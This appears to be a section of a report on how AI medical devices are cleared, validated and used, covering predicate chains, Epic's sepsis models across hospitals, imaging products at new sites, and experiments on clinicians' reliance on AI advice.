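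Both of these chains start with a De Novo product. The next maker compares its product with that one, a third maker compares its product with the second product, and so on. The maker of the newest product doesn't have to compare it with the first.

Small losses can add up from one predicate to the next. Suppose the first product has an AUROC of 0.92, and each later maker has to show only that its product is no more than 0.02 worse than its predicate. After five steps the AUROC could be 0.82, although every maker passed its test. Many makers improve on their predicates, but the comparison with a predicate doesn't by itself prevent this decline.

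The amount of new clinical testing varies a lot among devices. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 8.6% of the devices it reviewed had a reported formal clinical trial and 68.6% had a retrospective analysis of existing cases. The remaining 22.8% had no reported clinical testing and were cleared based on similarity to the predicate device. In a broader count described by Hayes (2025) in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*, 505 of 903 devices (55.9%) had clinical performance studies available at the time of clearance.

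An odd predicate doesn't mean a product is untested or bad. FDA reviewers still look at performance data, and Transpara has some of the best clinical evidence in the field despite its bone-fracture predicate. Buyers should look for studies of the product itself and give little weight to the name of its predicate. If a salesperson cites the Swedish trial of Transpara to sell a different breast product, the hospital should ask for that product's own results.

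### Why makers disclose little, and what critics reply

Makers that withhold details of their data and methods most often argue that these are trade secrets. In the pilot by Fehr and colleagues, two of the three companies withheld information for business reasons. Respondents said that describing their data would threaten their competitive advantage, and that they could disclose it only to regulators. The third company was willing to share even its source code, so companies evidently disagree about what they need to protect.

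The argument is stronger for source code and detailed labelling instructions, from which a competitor might learn something valuable. A competitor would gain little from the age and sex of the patients in a test, or from the sensitivity on each type of scanner. DeepHealth published the number of exams and patients it used to train one version of Saige-Dx, so at least one maker has judged that much safe to disclose. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* adds that openness may help makers in the end, because evidence of safety and reliability could speed up adoption.

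Sometimes the maker doesn't know the answer. One company in the pilot had bought some of its data from a broker and couldn't say when the data were collected. Another had trained its model on a public dataset that didn't include patients' demographic details. A hospital couldn't get these answers by promising confidentiality, but it would still benefit from learning that the maker doesn't have them.

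Cost explains why trials are missing better than it explains why product summaries leave out details such as the ages of test patients. Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that trials are expensive and uncertain, while investors in start-ups reward FDA clearance much more than proof of benefit. Insurers may also pay for a cleared product even if no one has shown that it helps patients. Walston and colleagues add that leading journals may not consider another test of an existing product novel enough, and that publishing elsewhere often costs money. But a maker that has already recorded its test patients' ages could add them to a summary at almost no cost.

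The third reason is patient confidentiality. One company in the pilot couldn't compare demographic groups because privacy rules had kept the necessary details out of its data. Patients may also decline to give their ethnicity. Walston and colleagues recommend that researchers label missing details as unknown and run a second test on a benchmark dataset that includes them. Publishing totals for large groups poses little risk to privacy, but a table with only two patients in a cell might put their privacy at risk.

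Confidential third-party audits could avoid some of these objections. An outside team would inspect the maker's records and test the product under a confidentiality agreement, then publish its findings without the trade secrets. Fehr and colleagues call for new ways to audit products that protect business secrets, and Walston and colleagues suggest a network of outside quality-assurance laboratories.

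In an audit of this kind, auditors would have to see the underlying records or run the product on cases the maker has never had. A questionnaire is not enough, because Fehr's team had no way to check whether the companies' answers were true. Ideally, someone independent would pay for the audit, since a laboratory that depends on makers for its income has a reason to be lenient. Makers would also have to agree to take part. Youssef and colleagues cite a European project that invited 19 makers to have their products tested side by side at several hospitals, and only 9 accepted.

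## How do products perform in hospitals that did not build them?

Epic's sepsis model is the best case for answering this question, because hundreds of US hospitals run it and several outside teams have tested it on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used version 2, and more than 100 organizations still used version 1, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

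### How Epic built the two versions

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018. It is a penalized logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score. The penalty keeps the weights small, so the model relies less on chance patterns. Epic developed it on 405,000 emergency visits and hospital stays (Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). The data came from three organizations that Epic hasn't named.

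The model's weak point was its label, the definition of sepsis it was trained to predict. Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs. A model built this way can score well by recognizing patients whom clinicians are already treating.

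Version 2 followed in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects some of the errors of the earlier ones. Epic replaced billing codes with the Sepsis-3 definition as the label. Epic narrowed 900 candidate variables to 66 features, according to Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Hospitals can run version 2 as supplied or retrain it on their own records. Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for retraining, as Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) note in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

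### The 2021 test of version 1

The best-known test of version 1 is *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), in which a University of Michigan team checked the scores from 38,455 hospitalizations in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, of which 843 involved sepsis, a PPV of 12%. It missed the other 1,709, or 67% of all sepsis cases.

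According to Jercich, Epic replied that the threshold of 6 was too low for ordinary ward staff and would suit a rapid response team that wants to screen broadly. But 6 was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8, and a higher threshold couldn't have changed the AUROC.

Epic also argued that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. These patients had sepsis and did not get antibiotics in time. The count comes from the study itself, but staff would have had to review about 38 flagged patients to find each one.

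### Counting scores from after treatment began

Researchers usually represent a hospital stay by its highest score. Suppose a patient's score is 4 in the morning, 9 after a doctor orders antibiotics at noon, and 20 after the patient meets the criteria for sepsis in the evening. With a threshold of 6, the model caught this case whether the researchers count every score or only those from before the patient met the criteria. If they count only the scores from before the antibiotics were ordered, the highest is 4 and the model missed the case.

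*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) applied all three rules to version 1, using data from 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first sign of treatment, if that came earlier | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

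Orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test counted as signs of treatment. In 85% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the criteria. If researchers include scores from after the order, they give the model credit for flagging sepsis that clinicians already suspect. With those scores excluded, version 1 did slightly worse than guessing.

Some of the fall occurs because the chart contains fewer results early in a stay, which leaves any model with less data. A doctor who orders a lactate test also hasn't necessarily recognized sepsis. But the AUROC was still just 0.53 when the team instead used the first blood culture, a more specific sign of suspected infection, as the cutoff.

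A spokesperson for Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organizations had studied the same model in clinical use, with different workflows, and had reported benefits for patients. A model with poor accuracy figures could still help if its alerts made staff look at the right patients sooner. Dutta and colleagues know of one study that suggests such a benefit. After a hospital introduced an alert based on version 1, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44%. However, that study used billing codes to identify sepsis. If staff became more alert to sepsis and recorded milder cases, the death rate would have fallen even without better care.

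### Version 2 in four health systems

Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters, 7,401 (3.3%) of them with sepsis, in four US health systems. Each system had retrained the model on its own records, and the researchers used the scores it produced in real time after it replaced version 1. Michigan and Oregon each supplied data from one large academic center, Emory from six hospitals around Atlanta, and MetroHealth from a safety-net hospital in Cleveland. The researchers set each system's threshold to catch 60% of its sepsis cases.

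| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning time | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

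Version 1 kept running silently on the same patients, so the comparison is fair. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV from 7% to 14%, and version 2 performed better in every system. Version 2 also depends less on what clinicians have already done. When the team counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUROC fell only to between 0.80 and 0.90. Warning time fell more in Oregon, where the median dropped to 3.4 hours and at least a quarter of the detected cases had almost no warning.

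False alarms remain a problem. Per 1,000 encounters at Michigan, the model would correctly flag about 25 patients, falsely flag about 163 and miss 16. At MetroHealth it would correctly flag 11, falsely flag about 40 and miss 7.

The real share of missed cases is higher because of the exclusions in the last row. Epic advises customers to ignore scores from the first hour until a complete blood count result is available. Patients who met the sepsis criteria before then had no usable score, so the team excluded them. At Michigan, they made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the model caught 42% of the cases there rather than 60%. The effect at another hospital depends on how quickly its laboratory returns blood counts.

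A hospital can't rely on another hospital's threshold. To catch 60% of cases, Emory needed a threshold of 37 and Michigan needed one of 14, so Michigan would catch fewer than 60% with Emory's threshold.

Wong and colleagues think results varied so much because the model is better at finding infections that patients arrive with than infections that develop during a stay. In Emory's hospitals, 72% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. The mix of patients probably contributes too. Half of MetroHealth's encounters lasted about five hours or less, and patients who soon go home are easy to rank as low risk, as they were at Mass General Brigham.

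Version 1's AUROC also varied, from 0.54 to 0.72 across a network of nine hospitals, and was lower where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common (Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). A referral center with very sick patients is therefore likely to see results closer to Michigan's than to MetroHealth's.

The 2026 test could have made version 2 look more accurate than it was, because its alerts were live. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, both of which count toward the Sepsis-3 definition, so some alerts could have been counted as correct because of the orders they prompted. However, the recorded rate of sepsis didn't change after the switch, so the effect was probably small.

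### Counting patients or counting predictions

Version 2 gives each patient a new score every 15 minutes, so researchers can count each patient once or count every prediction. The two methods can give very different results.

In a simplified example, a model scores two patients once an hour. The first develops sepsis at hour 30, and her score was above the threshold at hours 2 to 5 and again at hours 25 to 29. The second never develops sepsis, but his score was above the threshold for six hours. If alarms are counted by patient, one is true and one is false, so the PPV is 50%. If each hourly prediction is counted separately, and is correct only if sepsis begins within eight hours, the first patient contributes five correct alarms and four false ones, and the second contributes six false ones. The PPV is then 5 out of 15, or 33%.

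Tuttle and colleagues did both on 31,951 hospitalizations at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals around Boston. They used version 2 without retraining it locally and set the threshold at 25, which Epic suggests for a first evaluation. Clinicians didn't see the scores.

| | By patient | By prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PPV | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts per true alert | 6 | 24 |

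They argue that the count by patient is biased in the model's favor. For patients with sepsis, the count used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, so earlier false alarms were left out. For everyone else, it used the highest score of the whole stay. Researchers can choose scores this way only because they know afterwards who developed sepsis and when. Patients without sepsis also had much shorter stays, with a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days, so the model had less time to raise a false alarm about them.

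The gap in AUROC was much smaller elsewhere. Wong and colleagues got 0.75 to 0.86 when they evaluated each prediction separately and looked four hours ahead, and Dutta's team got 0.84 over eight hours. Both teams had retrained the model, which may have helped. The way they calculated AUROC may also have contributed. Tuttle and colleagues calculated it for each hour of the stay and averaged the results, so giving higher scores early in the stay, when most sepsis begins, did not raise their AUROC. It would have raised the other teams' AUROCs if they pooled the predictions from all hours.

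The PPV was low in all of these analyses. In the four health systems, staff would have had to check between 24 and 69 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within four hours. Over the whole stay, the figure was 4 to 8.

The count a hospital needs depends on what an alert does. If the first alert puts a patient on a watch list and later alerts change nothing, the count by patient is a reasonable guide. If every alert interrupts a nurse, the hospital should look at the count by prediction.

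Many hospitals mute repeat alerts for some hours. Wong and colleagues simulated this with an eight-hour pause, which greatly reduced the number of alerts but left the PPV low. At Tufts, muting lowered the AUROC to 0.53, probably because patients who later developed sepsis often had an early false alarm, and the pause that followed muted the later, useful alert.

### Epic's figures and independent ones

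Patel and colleagues pooled the AUROCs from 22 independent studies of Epic's prediction tools. The studies were published up to August 2025 and cover the older sepsis model, version 1.

| Tool | Epic's AUROC | Independent AUROC, pooled | Lowest and highest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration index | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
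| End-of-life care index | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

On average, the deterioration index performed about as well as Epic had reported. Its lowest result came from a study of only 500 patients, all with COVID-19. For the other four tools, the independent figure was lower than the reported one, but the size of the gap is less certain than it looks.

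The pooled figure for sepsis combines 11 results from only two health systems, nine from the network mentioned above and two from Michigan that covered overlapping years. Two of the three studies of the end-of-life index, which predicts death within a year, included only cancer patients. Patients are harder to rank by risk when nearly all of them are seriously ill. In the third study, which covered 215,731 people aged 65 or over, the AUROC was 0.82, still clearly below Epic's 0.89. The lowest result for readmission came from 467 patients receiving intravenous antibiotics outside the hospital.

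The last column is more useful to a hospital than the averages. Patel and colleagues estimate that at least 93% of the variation between results comes from real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the pooled average is a poor guide to how a tool will perform in any particular hospital.

### What a lower figure shows about the maker's claim

Epic's figures for version 1 could be correct despite the AUROC of 0.63 at Michigan. According to the University of Michigan, Karandeep Singh, who worked on the 2021 study, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides had defined sepsis and its onset differently. Later work by Kamran and colleagues supports this, because the same model in the same hospital had an AUROC of 0.87 or 0.62 depending on which scores they counted. Another independent study, which identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, found 0.83, at the top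 of Epic's range. To show that Epic had miscalculated, someone would have to repeat its test using Epic's definition and data.

The 2021 result shows that Epic had answered a less useful question. Hospitals want a warning about patients whose sepsis nobody has noticed yet. An AUROC based on billing codes and the time of treatment can be accurate and still barely measure how well the model provides that warning.

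For version 2, Epic and the independent teams used much the same definition, and their results were similar. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 to Wong's team, while Dutta and colleagues cite a slightly higher range of 0.84 to 0.88. The independent teams found per-patient AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 in the four health systems, 0.89 at Mass General Brigham and 0.86 at Tufts. At a sensitivity of 60%, Epic had reported a PPV of 14% to 20%, and Mass General Brigham found 20%.

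Dutta and colleagues suggest that the model maintained its performance because they had trained it on local data. That is plausible, but Tufts used the model without retraining it, and the AUROC there was also within Epic's range. Version 2 also differs from version 1 in its label and type of model, and either could explain the improvement. None of these teams compared retrained and unretrained copies on the same patients, so their results don't show how much retraining adds.

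### Imaging products at new sites

Fewer studies compare imaging models' performance at a new hospital with their performance where they were developed. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* covers six CT and MRI studies, in which the median fall in AUROC was about 0.03. It cites an earlier review of 86 algorithms, in which 81% did worse on outside data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10. The smaller fall in the newer review is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that models now generalize better.

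Only one of the six tested a model that the review describes as CE-marked. The model detects prostate cancer on MRI, and its performance stayed close to the original figures. Its AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.91, and its sensitivity and specificity each fell by one percentage point, to 95% and 67%.

A model that distinguishes COVID-19 from influenza on chest CT had nearly the same AUROC on new patients (0.90, down from 0.91), but its sensitivity fell from 87.9% to 83.4% and its specificity rose from 87.2% to 91.2%. It apparently ranked the new patients about as well as before but gave them lower scores, so fewer crossed the threshold. Lowering the threshold might be enough to correct this. Google's mammography system had the opposite problem in London, where it would have recalled too many women if the team had not raised its thresholds.

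Kelly and colleagues report that, in the earlier British test, that system had a higher sensitivity than the first human reader (54.1% against 43.7%) and a slightly lower specificity (94.3% against 95.2%). These sensitivities can't be compared directly with the 91.2% that Therapixel reported for MammoScreen 3. Kelly's team followed the women for 39 months, so their count could include cancers that were hard or impossible to see at the time of the mammogram.

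Changing how a model is trained can also restore performance. A model that finds multiple sclerosis lesions on brain MRI had an AUROC of 0.836 on outside data. Adding computer-generated lesions to the training images raised it to 0.933, close to the 0.95 the model had reached on data from its original source.

### Several products on the same images

Ideally, a hospital could compare products tested on the same patients against the same reference standard. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (2026) tested two commercial products this way, using 1,707 chest X-rays from a referral center. Each patient also had a CT scan, which shows far more than an X-ray, within 14 days. One product was more sensitive for fractures, nodules and fluid around the lungs, but less specific for these findings than the other.

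That result doesn't establish which product is better. The first maker may have chosen a lower threshold, and with equal thresholds the two might perform alike. A hospital would need to compare their AUROCs, or their specificity at the same sensitivity.

The choice of reference standard also had a large effect. The CT scans confirmed 3,573 abnormalities, but radiologists could see only 1,981 of them (55%) on the X-rays, and the researchers calculated sensitivity from those alone. A product that finds 80% of the visible abnormalities and none of the others would have a sensitivity of 80% by this method and 44% if every abnormality on CT counted. The first figure is a fairer measure of the software, but the second is more relevant to a doctor who wants to know whether an unmarked X-ray rules out disease.

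Two lung-nodule products did worse than radiologists in *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists* (2026). On chest CT scans from 102 patients with 353 nodules or masses, the radiologists found 90% to 94% of the nodules and masses, while the products found 80% to 89%. The products made 5.3 to 8.0 false marks per scan, compared with 1.6 to 3.6 for the radiologists. By these figures, about a quarter to just over a third of the products' marks were correct.

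The products and the radiologists tended to miss different lesions. Radiologists had trouble with faint, hazy nodules, while the software did worse on large masses, nodules near the center of the lung and patients with many nodules. A radiologist who uses the software might therefore find more than either does alone, but would have to dismiss several false marks on every scan. The scans had slices 5 mm thick, so a hospital that uses thinner slices could get different results.

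Makers can also affect which products get compared. *Multivendor comparison study of artificial intelligence software for automated fracture detection* (2025) set out to compare the four authorized products for finding fractures on children's X-rays. The makers of BoneView, RBfracture and Milvue Suite took part, but AZmed, which makes Rayvolve, declined. A company may have good reasons to decline, such as the cost of supporting a test. But if companies that expect poor results are more likely to decline, published comparisons will make the products on the market look better than they are.

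## Do clinicians decide better when they know how a product works?

Radiologists who use the lung-nodule products described above have to tell correct marks from false ones. The usual argument for telling clinicians how a product works is that it helps them do this. Experiments support this only in part. Warnings about errors have made people more careful, but explanations of individual results often make no difference. Researchers have hardly tested whether knowing the source of the training data helps.

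### Why clinicians might need the information

Clinicians have to judge when to overrule a product, and that can depend on the patient. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Why FDA Must Increase Transparency of Medical Devices Powered by Artificial Intelligence* describes a Mayo Clinic tool that predicts atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The tool was highly accurate in the clinic's general patients but only slightly better than chance in some groups, such as patients who had just had a certain type of heart surgery. A doctor who knows this can ignore the score after that surgery.

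Clinicians also have to explain their decisions to patients, and often have to answer for a diagnosis that turns out to be wrong. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (2026) tested labels for an AI device in cardiology. Patients' trust depended most on a clinician's oversight, regulatory approval, high performance and what the AI added to their care. They cared less about whether the validation was external or internal. If patients trust a device because their doctor oversees it, the doctor needs to understand it well enough to do that.

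Clinicians could learn four kinds of things about a product, and the evidence differs for each.

| Kind of information | Example | Tested for an effect on decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of one output | A heat map of the area that raised the score | Often, with mixed results |
| General error rates | One in five recommendations is wrong | Rarely, with promising results in students |
| Known blind spots | The product often misses large masses | Rarely, and mostly indirectly |
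| Data provenance | The training X-rays came from two US hospitals | Apparently not on its own |

### What clinicians ask for

In *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a model's predictions about prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know not only why the model had reached a particular result but also its strengths and limits, what its designers had optimized it for, and its "subjective point-of-view", such as whether it tended to grade cancers too severely. They compared this information with what they know about a colleague they ask for a second opinion.

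*Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) reports similar answers from Dutch clinicians. Most wanted to compare their patient with the patients in the training data, so they asked where the data came from, how many patients were included and who had been left out. They found the AUROC hard to use and wanted specific warnings about when not to use a product. But the study interviewed only eight clinicians, all from academic or specialized centers. Another eight declined for lack of time, and they might have asked for less information.

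*Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology* (2025) reports interviews with 20 clinicians about devices that respond to brain signals. Only four questioned whether the training data would represent their patients. In *Attitude and perception toward artificial intelligence among German physicians* (2026), 87% of physicians agreed that the treating physician must always be able to understand an AI result, but more than half didn't know where to find reliable information about AI in health care.

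These preferences are weak evidence of what would improve decisions. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites earlier work showing that clinicians may say they are skeptical of AI advice and still rely on it.

### How much harm wrong advice does

The best-known experiment on wrong advice is by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), whose figures appear in *Augmentation or erosion*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. These gaps include any help from correct suggestions, so they overstate how much wrong suggestions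 lowered accuracy compared with working alone.

Other experiments did compare wrong advice with no advice. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), a pilot study of lung cancer on chest X-rays, radiologists missed 2.7% of abnormalities without AI and 21% to 33% when the AI wrongly reported the image as normal.

Experience protects some clinicians from automation bias. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports results for scans on which the software had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers called 63% of these scans unremarkable without the software and 23% with it. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable in both cases. However, the study had only nine readers, and the experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study were still substantially affected.

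A product can be worth using even if people sometimes follow its mistakes. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a language model. Changes that improved an answer outnumbered changes that made it worse by nearly five to one. But when a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time.

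Whether the gains outweigh the losses depends on how often the product is right. Let a be the share of cases in which its advice is correct, g the gain in accuracy from correct advice and h the loss from wrong advice. Accuracy improves overall if

a × g > (1 − a) × h, or a > h / (g + h).

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), dermatologists gained 3 percentage points from correct advice and lost 7 from wrong advice. The product would therefore have to be right more than 70% of the time (7 / (3 + 7)) to help them overall. Information about a product is useful if it reduces the loss from wrong advice without reducing the gain from correct advice by too much. Making clinicians distrust all advice would reduce both.

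### Explanations of one output

The most common remedy researchers have tested is to explain the individual result, often by highlighting an area of the image. In an influential early randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), clinicians diagnosed hospital patients from written cases. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), advice from a systematically biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy in that study, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

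Later evidence is no more consistent. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, 13 of which measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes one of the better studies of this question. Thirty-five neurosurgeons reading brain MRI scans improved from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding an explanation raised this to 88.5%, a further gain that could easily be due to chance.

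One likely reason is that a highlighted area shows what influenced the model, but the clinician still has to decide whether it is a real lesion, a harmless shadow or a shortcut. Explanations made wrong advice more persuasive in three of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, but lowered clinicians' trust in wrong advice in two others.

Showing clinicians how confident the model is in a result can also make their decisions worse. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) reports a web experiment on breast cancer with 28 health professionals. High confidence scores increased their trust but led them to rely on the system too much and made them less accurate. Such scores are especially risky if the product is poorly calibrated.

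### Error rates

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) varied what people knew about a product's error rate. They asked 175 Spanish university students to classify images of fictitious tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI suggested an answer for each of 60 images. It was wrong on ten, all with 40% dark and 60% light cells. The students then classified 25 more images without the AI. The table shows how often they misclassified the type of image that the AI got wrong.

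| What the researchers told the students | Errors with the AI | Errors afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |

The warning about errors reduced the harm, and students who heard it did no worse on images where the AI was right. Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to emphasize errors than accuracy. Their data support this only weakly, because the difference between the two wordings was not statistically significant. The clearest difference was between students who heard "20% wrong" and those who heard nothing, and it appeared only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase.

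In a second experiment, a general warning about possible errors and bias, without a percentage, also helped. But in a third, students who had the warning and the AI still made more errors than students who worked alone.

The students with no accuracy information later estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than either of the other groups, yet they had followed its wrong advice most often. So the warning probably worked by prompting students to check the suggestions rather than by teaching them the error rate. Clinicians face harder tasks than counting colored cells, and they may be unable to spot an error even when they check. One of the clinician studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed found that sharing performance figures increased trust, but more trust does not necessarily lead to better decisions.

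*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether clinicians can learn a product's weaknesses by using it. In the study, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients and saw after each one whether the patient recovered. An AI had labeled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as barely sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

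The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others, and afterwards rated it as clearly more effective in the first group. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the first group and 48% of the second would recover, purely because more of the first group got the drug, so the physicians' own choices made the labels look right. The researchers told none of the physicians anything about how the AI was built or tested, so the experiment can't show whether that information would have helped.

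### Blind spots

A more useful warning in the tissue-image experiment would have named the type of image that the AI got wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The cases were real patients with acute respiratory failure, and an AI scored the likelihood of three causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and six with it. For three of those six, at least one of the AI's scores was probably wrong.

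The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to two groups. One group saw every score, and the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the doubtful ones. The table covers only the doubtful scores.

| | No AI | Doubtful score shown | Message instead of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

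The message prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken the missing score as a sign that the patient didn't have the disease, even though they had to tick a box confirming that it wasn't one. In respiratory failure, missing a needed treatment may well be more harmful than giving an unneeded one.

Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by 2 points among those who had. Experience may help, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to compare the groups formally. The test also favored the message because the researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which scores to hide, which a product in a hospital can't do.

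*Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) describes a different approach, in which a Google team taught pathologists about a product's weaknesses before they used it. The team prepared slides for 20 pathologists who would grade prostate biopsies with an AI assistant. Performance figures alone didn't help the pathologists decide when to rely on the assistant, and they wanted to know how its errors compared with their own. The team therefore used one such comparison to advise pathologists who were unsure whether a cancer was grade group 1 or 2 to consider the assistant's suggestion carefully if it was 1, because pathologists tend to grade such cancers too high.

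Of the 17 pathologists who gave feedback at the end, nine mentioned this rule. With the assistant, their accuracy was 78%, compared with 72% for the other eight. Without it, the groups were about equal, at 71% and 69%. The difference is encouraging, but the team made the comparison only after seeing the feedback, and every pathologist had received the slides. Those who remembered the rule may simply have paid more attention to the assistant.

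### Data provenance

Jackson and colleagues don't list data provenance among the factors that the 45 studies tested. The Google slides described the training data and the qualifications of the pathologists who labeled it, but everyone saw that information together with the rule about grading. Some pathologists said they trusted the assistant more because it agreed well with specialists in urological cancer, though more trust improves decisions only when the product is right.

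Provenance is also hard to use at the bedside because models trained on identical data can perform very differently for the same group of patients, as Yang and colleagues found. People who choose and test products for a hospital can use provenance to decide which patients to include in a local test. Bedside clinicians will probably benefit more from the test's results than from provenance.

### Who has time to read this?

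The main practical objection is that clinicians won't read documentation between patients. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, an interview study from a European network, reports a lack of time, structured training and relevant information from makers. It recommends mandatory standard documents such as model cards, which state a model's purpose, performance and limits. The next section examines the US government's argument that model cards go unread. Even the Google pathologists, who got a short summary every week for eight weeks, often didn't mention its most useful advice.

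Lack of time also makes it harder for clinicians to catch a product's errors, although relying on the product can help them when it is right. In one study in Jackson and colleagues' review, a time limit made clinicians less accurate without AI, and relying on the AI made up for the loss.

Supporters of disclosure reply that someone else should read the documents and pass on the parts that matter. Training is one way to pass them on. Before the experiment in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026), the maker gave 22 mammogram readers a 10-minute video and 100 cases that showed the AI's decision next to the true answer. Cases like these show readers what kinds of mistakes the product makes, which a table of accuracy figures can't do. *Teaching AI for Radiology Applications* (2025), a syllabus from four professional societies, recommends that users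 learn how these products fail and which uses the FDA has cleared.

Another way is to put the information on the screen. Participants in the study by Mingels and colleagues wanted a short version inside the software they already use, with details for those who want them and active warnings against unsuitable uses. Pew also suggests building the information into the health record.

A hospital can also write local rules, which take the least effort for staff to follow. For example, it could hide the Mayo Clinic tool's score after the type of surgery in which the tool fails, so nobody would need to remember the exception. The experiment with the "defers to you" message suggests the hospital should check how staff interpret the missing score.

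This reply is sensible, but little evidence supports it. Only 2 of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review took place in real clinical settings, and none gave clinicians feedback on their performance with the AI. One of the studies found that teaching clinicians about AI didn't change their trust in it.

### Who answers for an error

Physicians are often held responsible in malpractice cases that involve AI, according to AJMC (2026), though hospitals can also be liable and liability varies by case. Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall, told AJMC that software companies will probably be better placed to protect themselves. One way is through their contracts with hospitals, which a later section covers.

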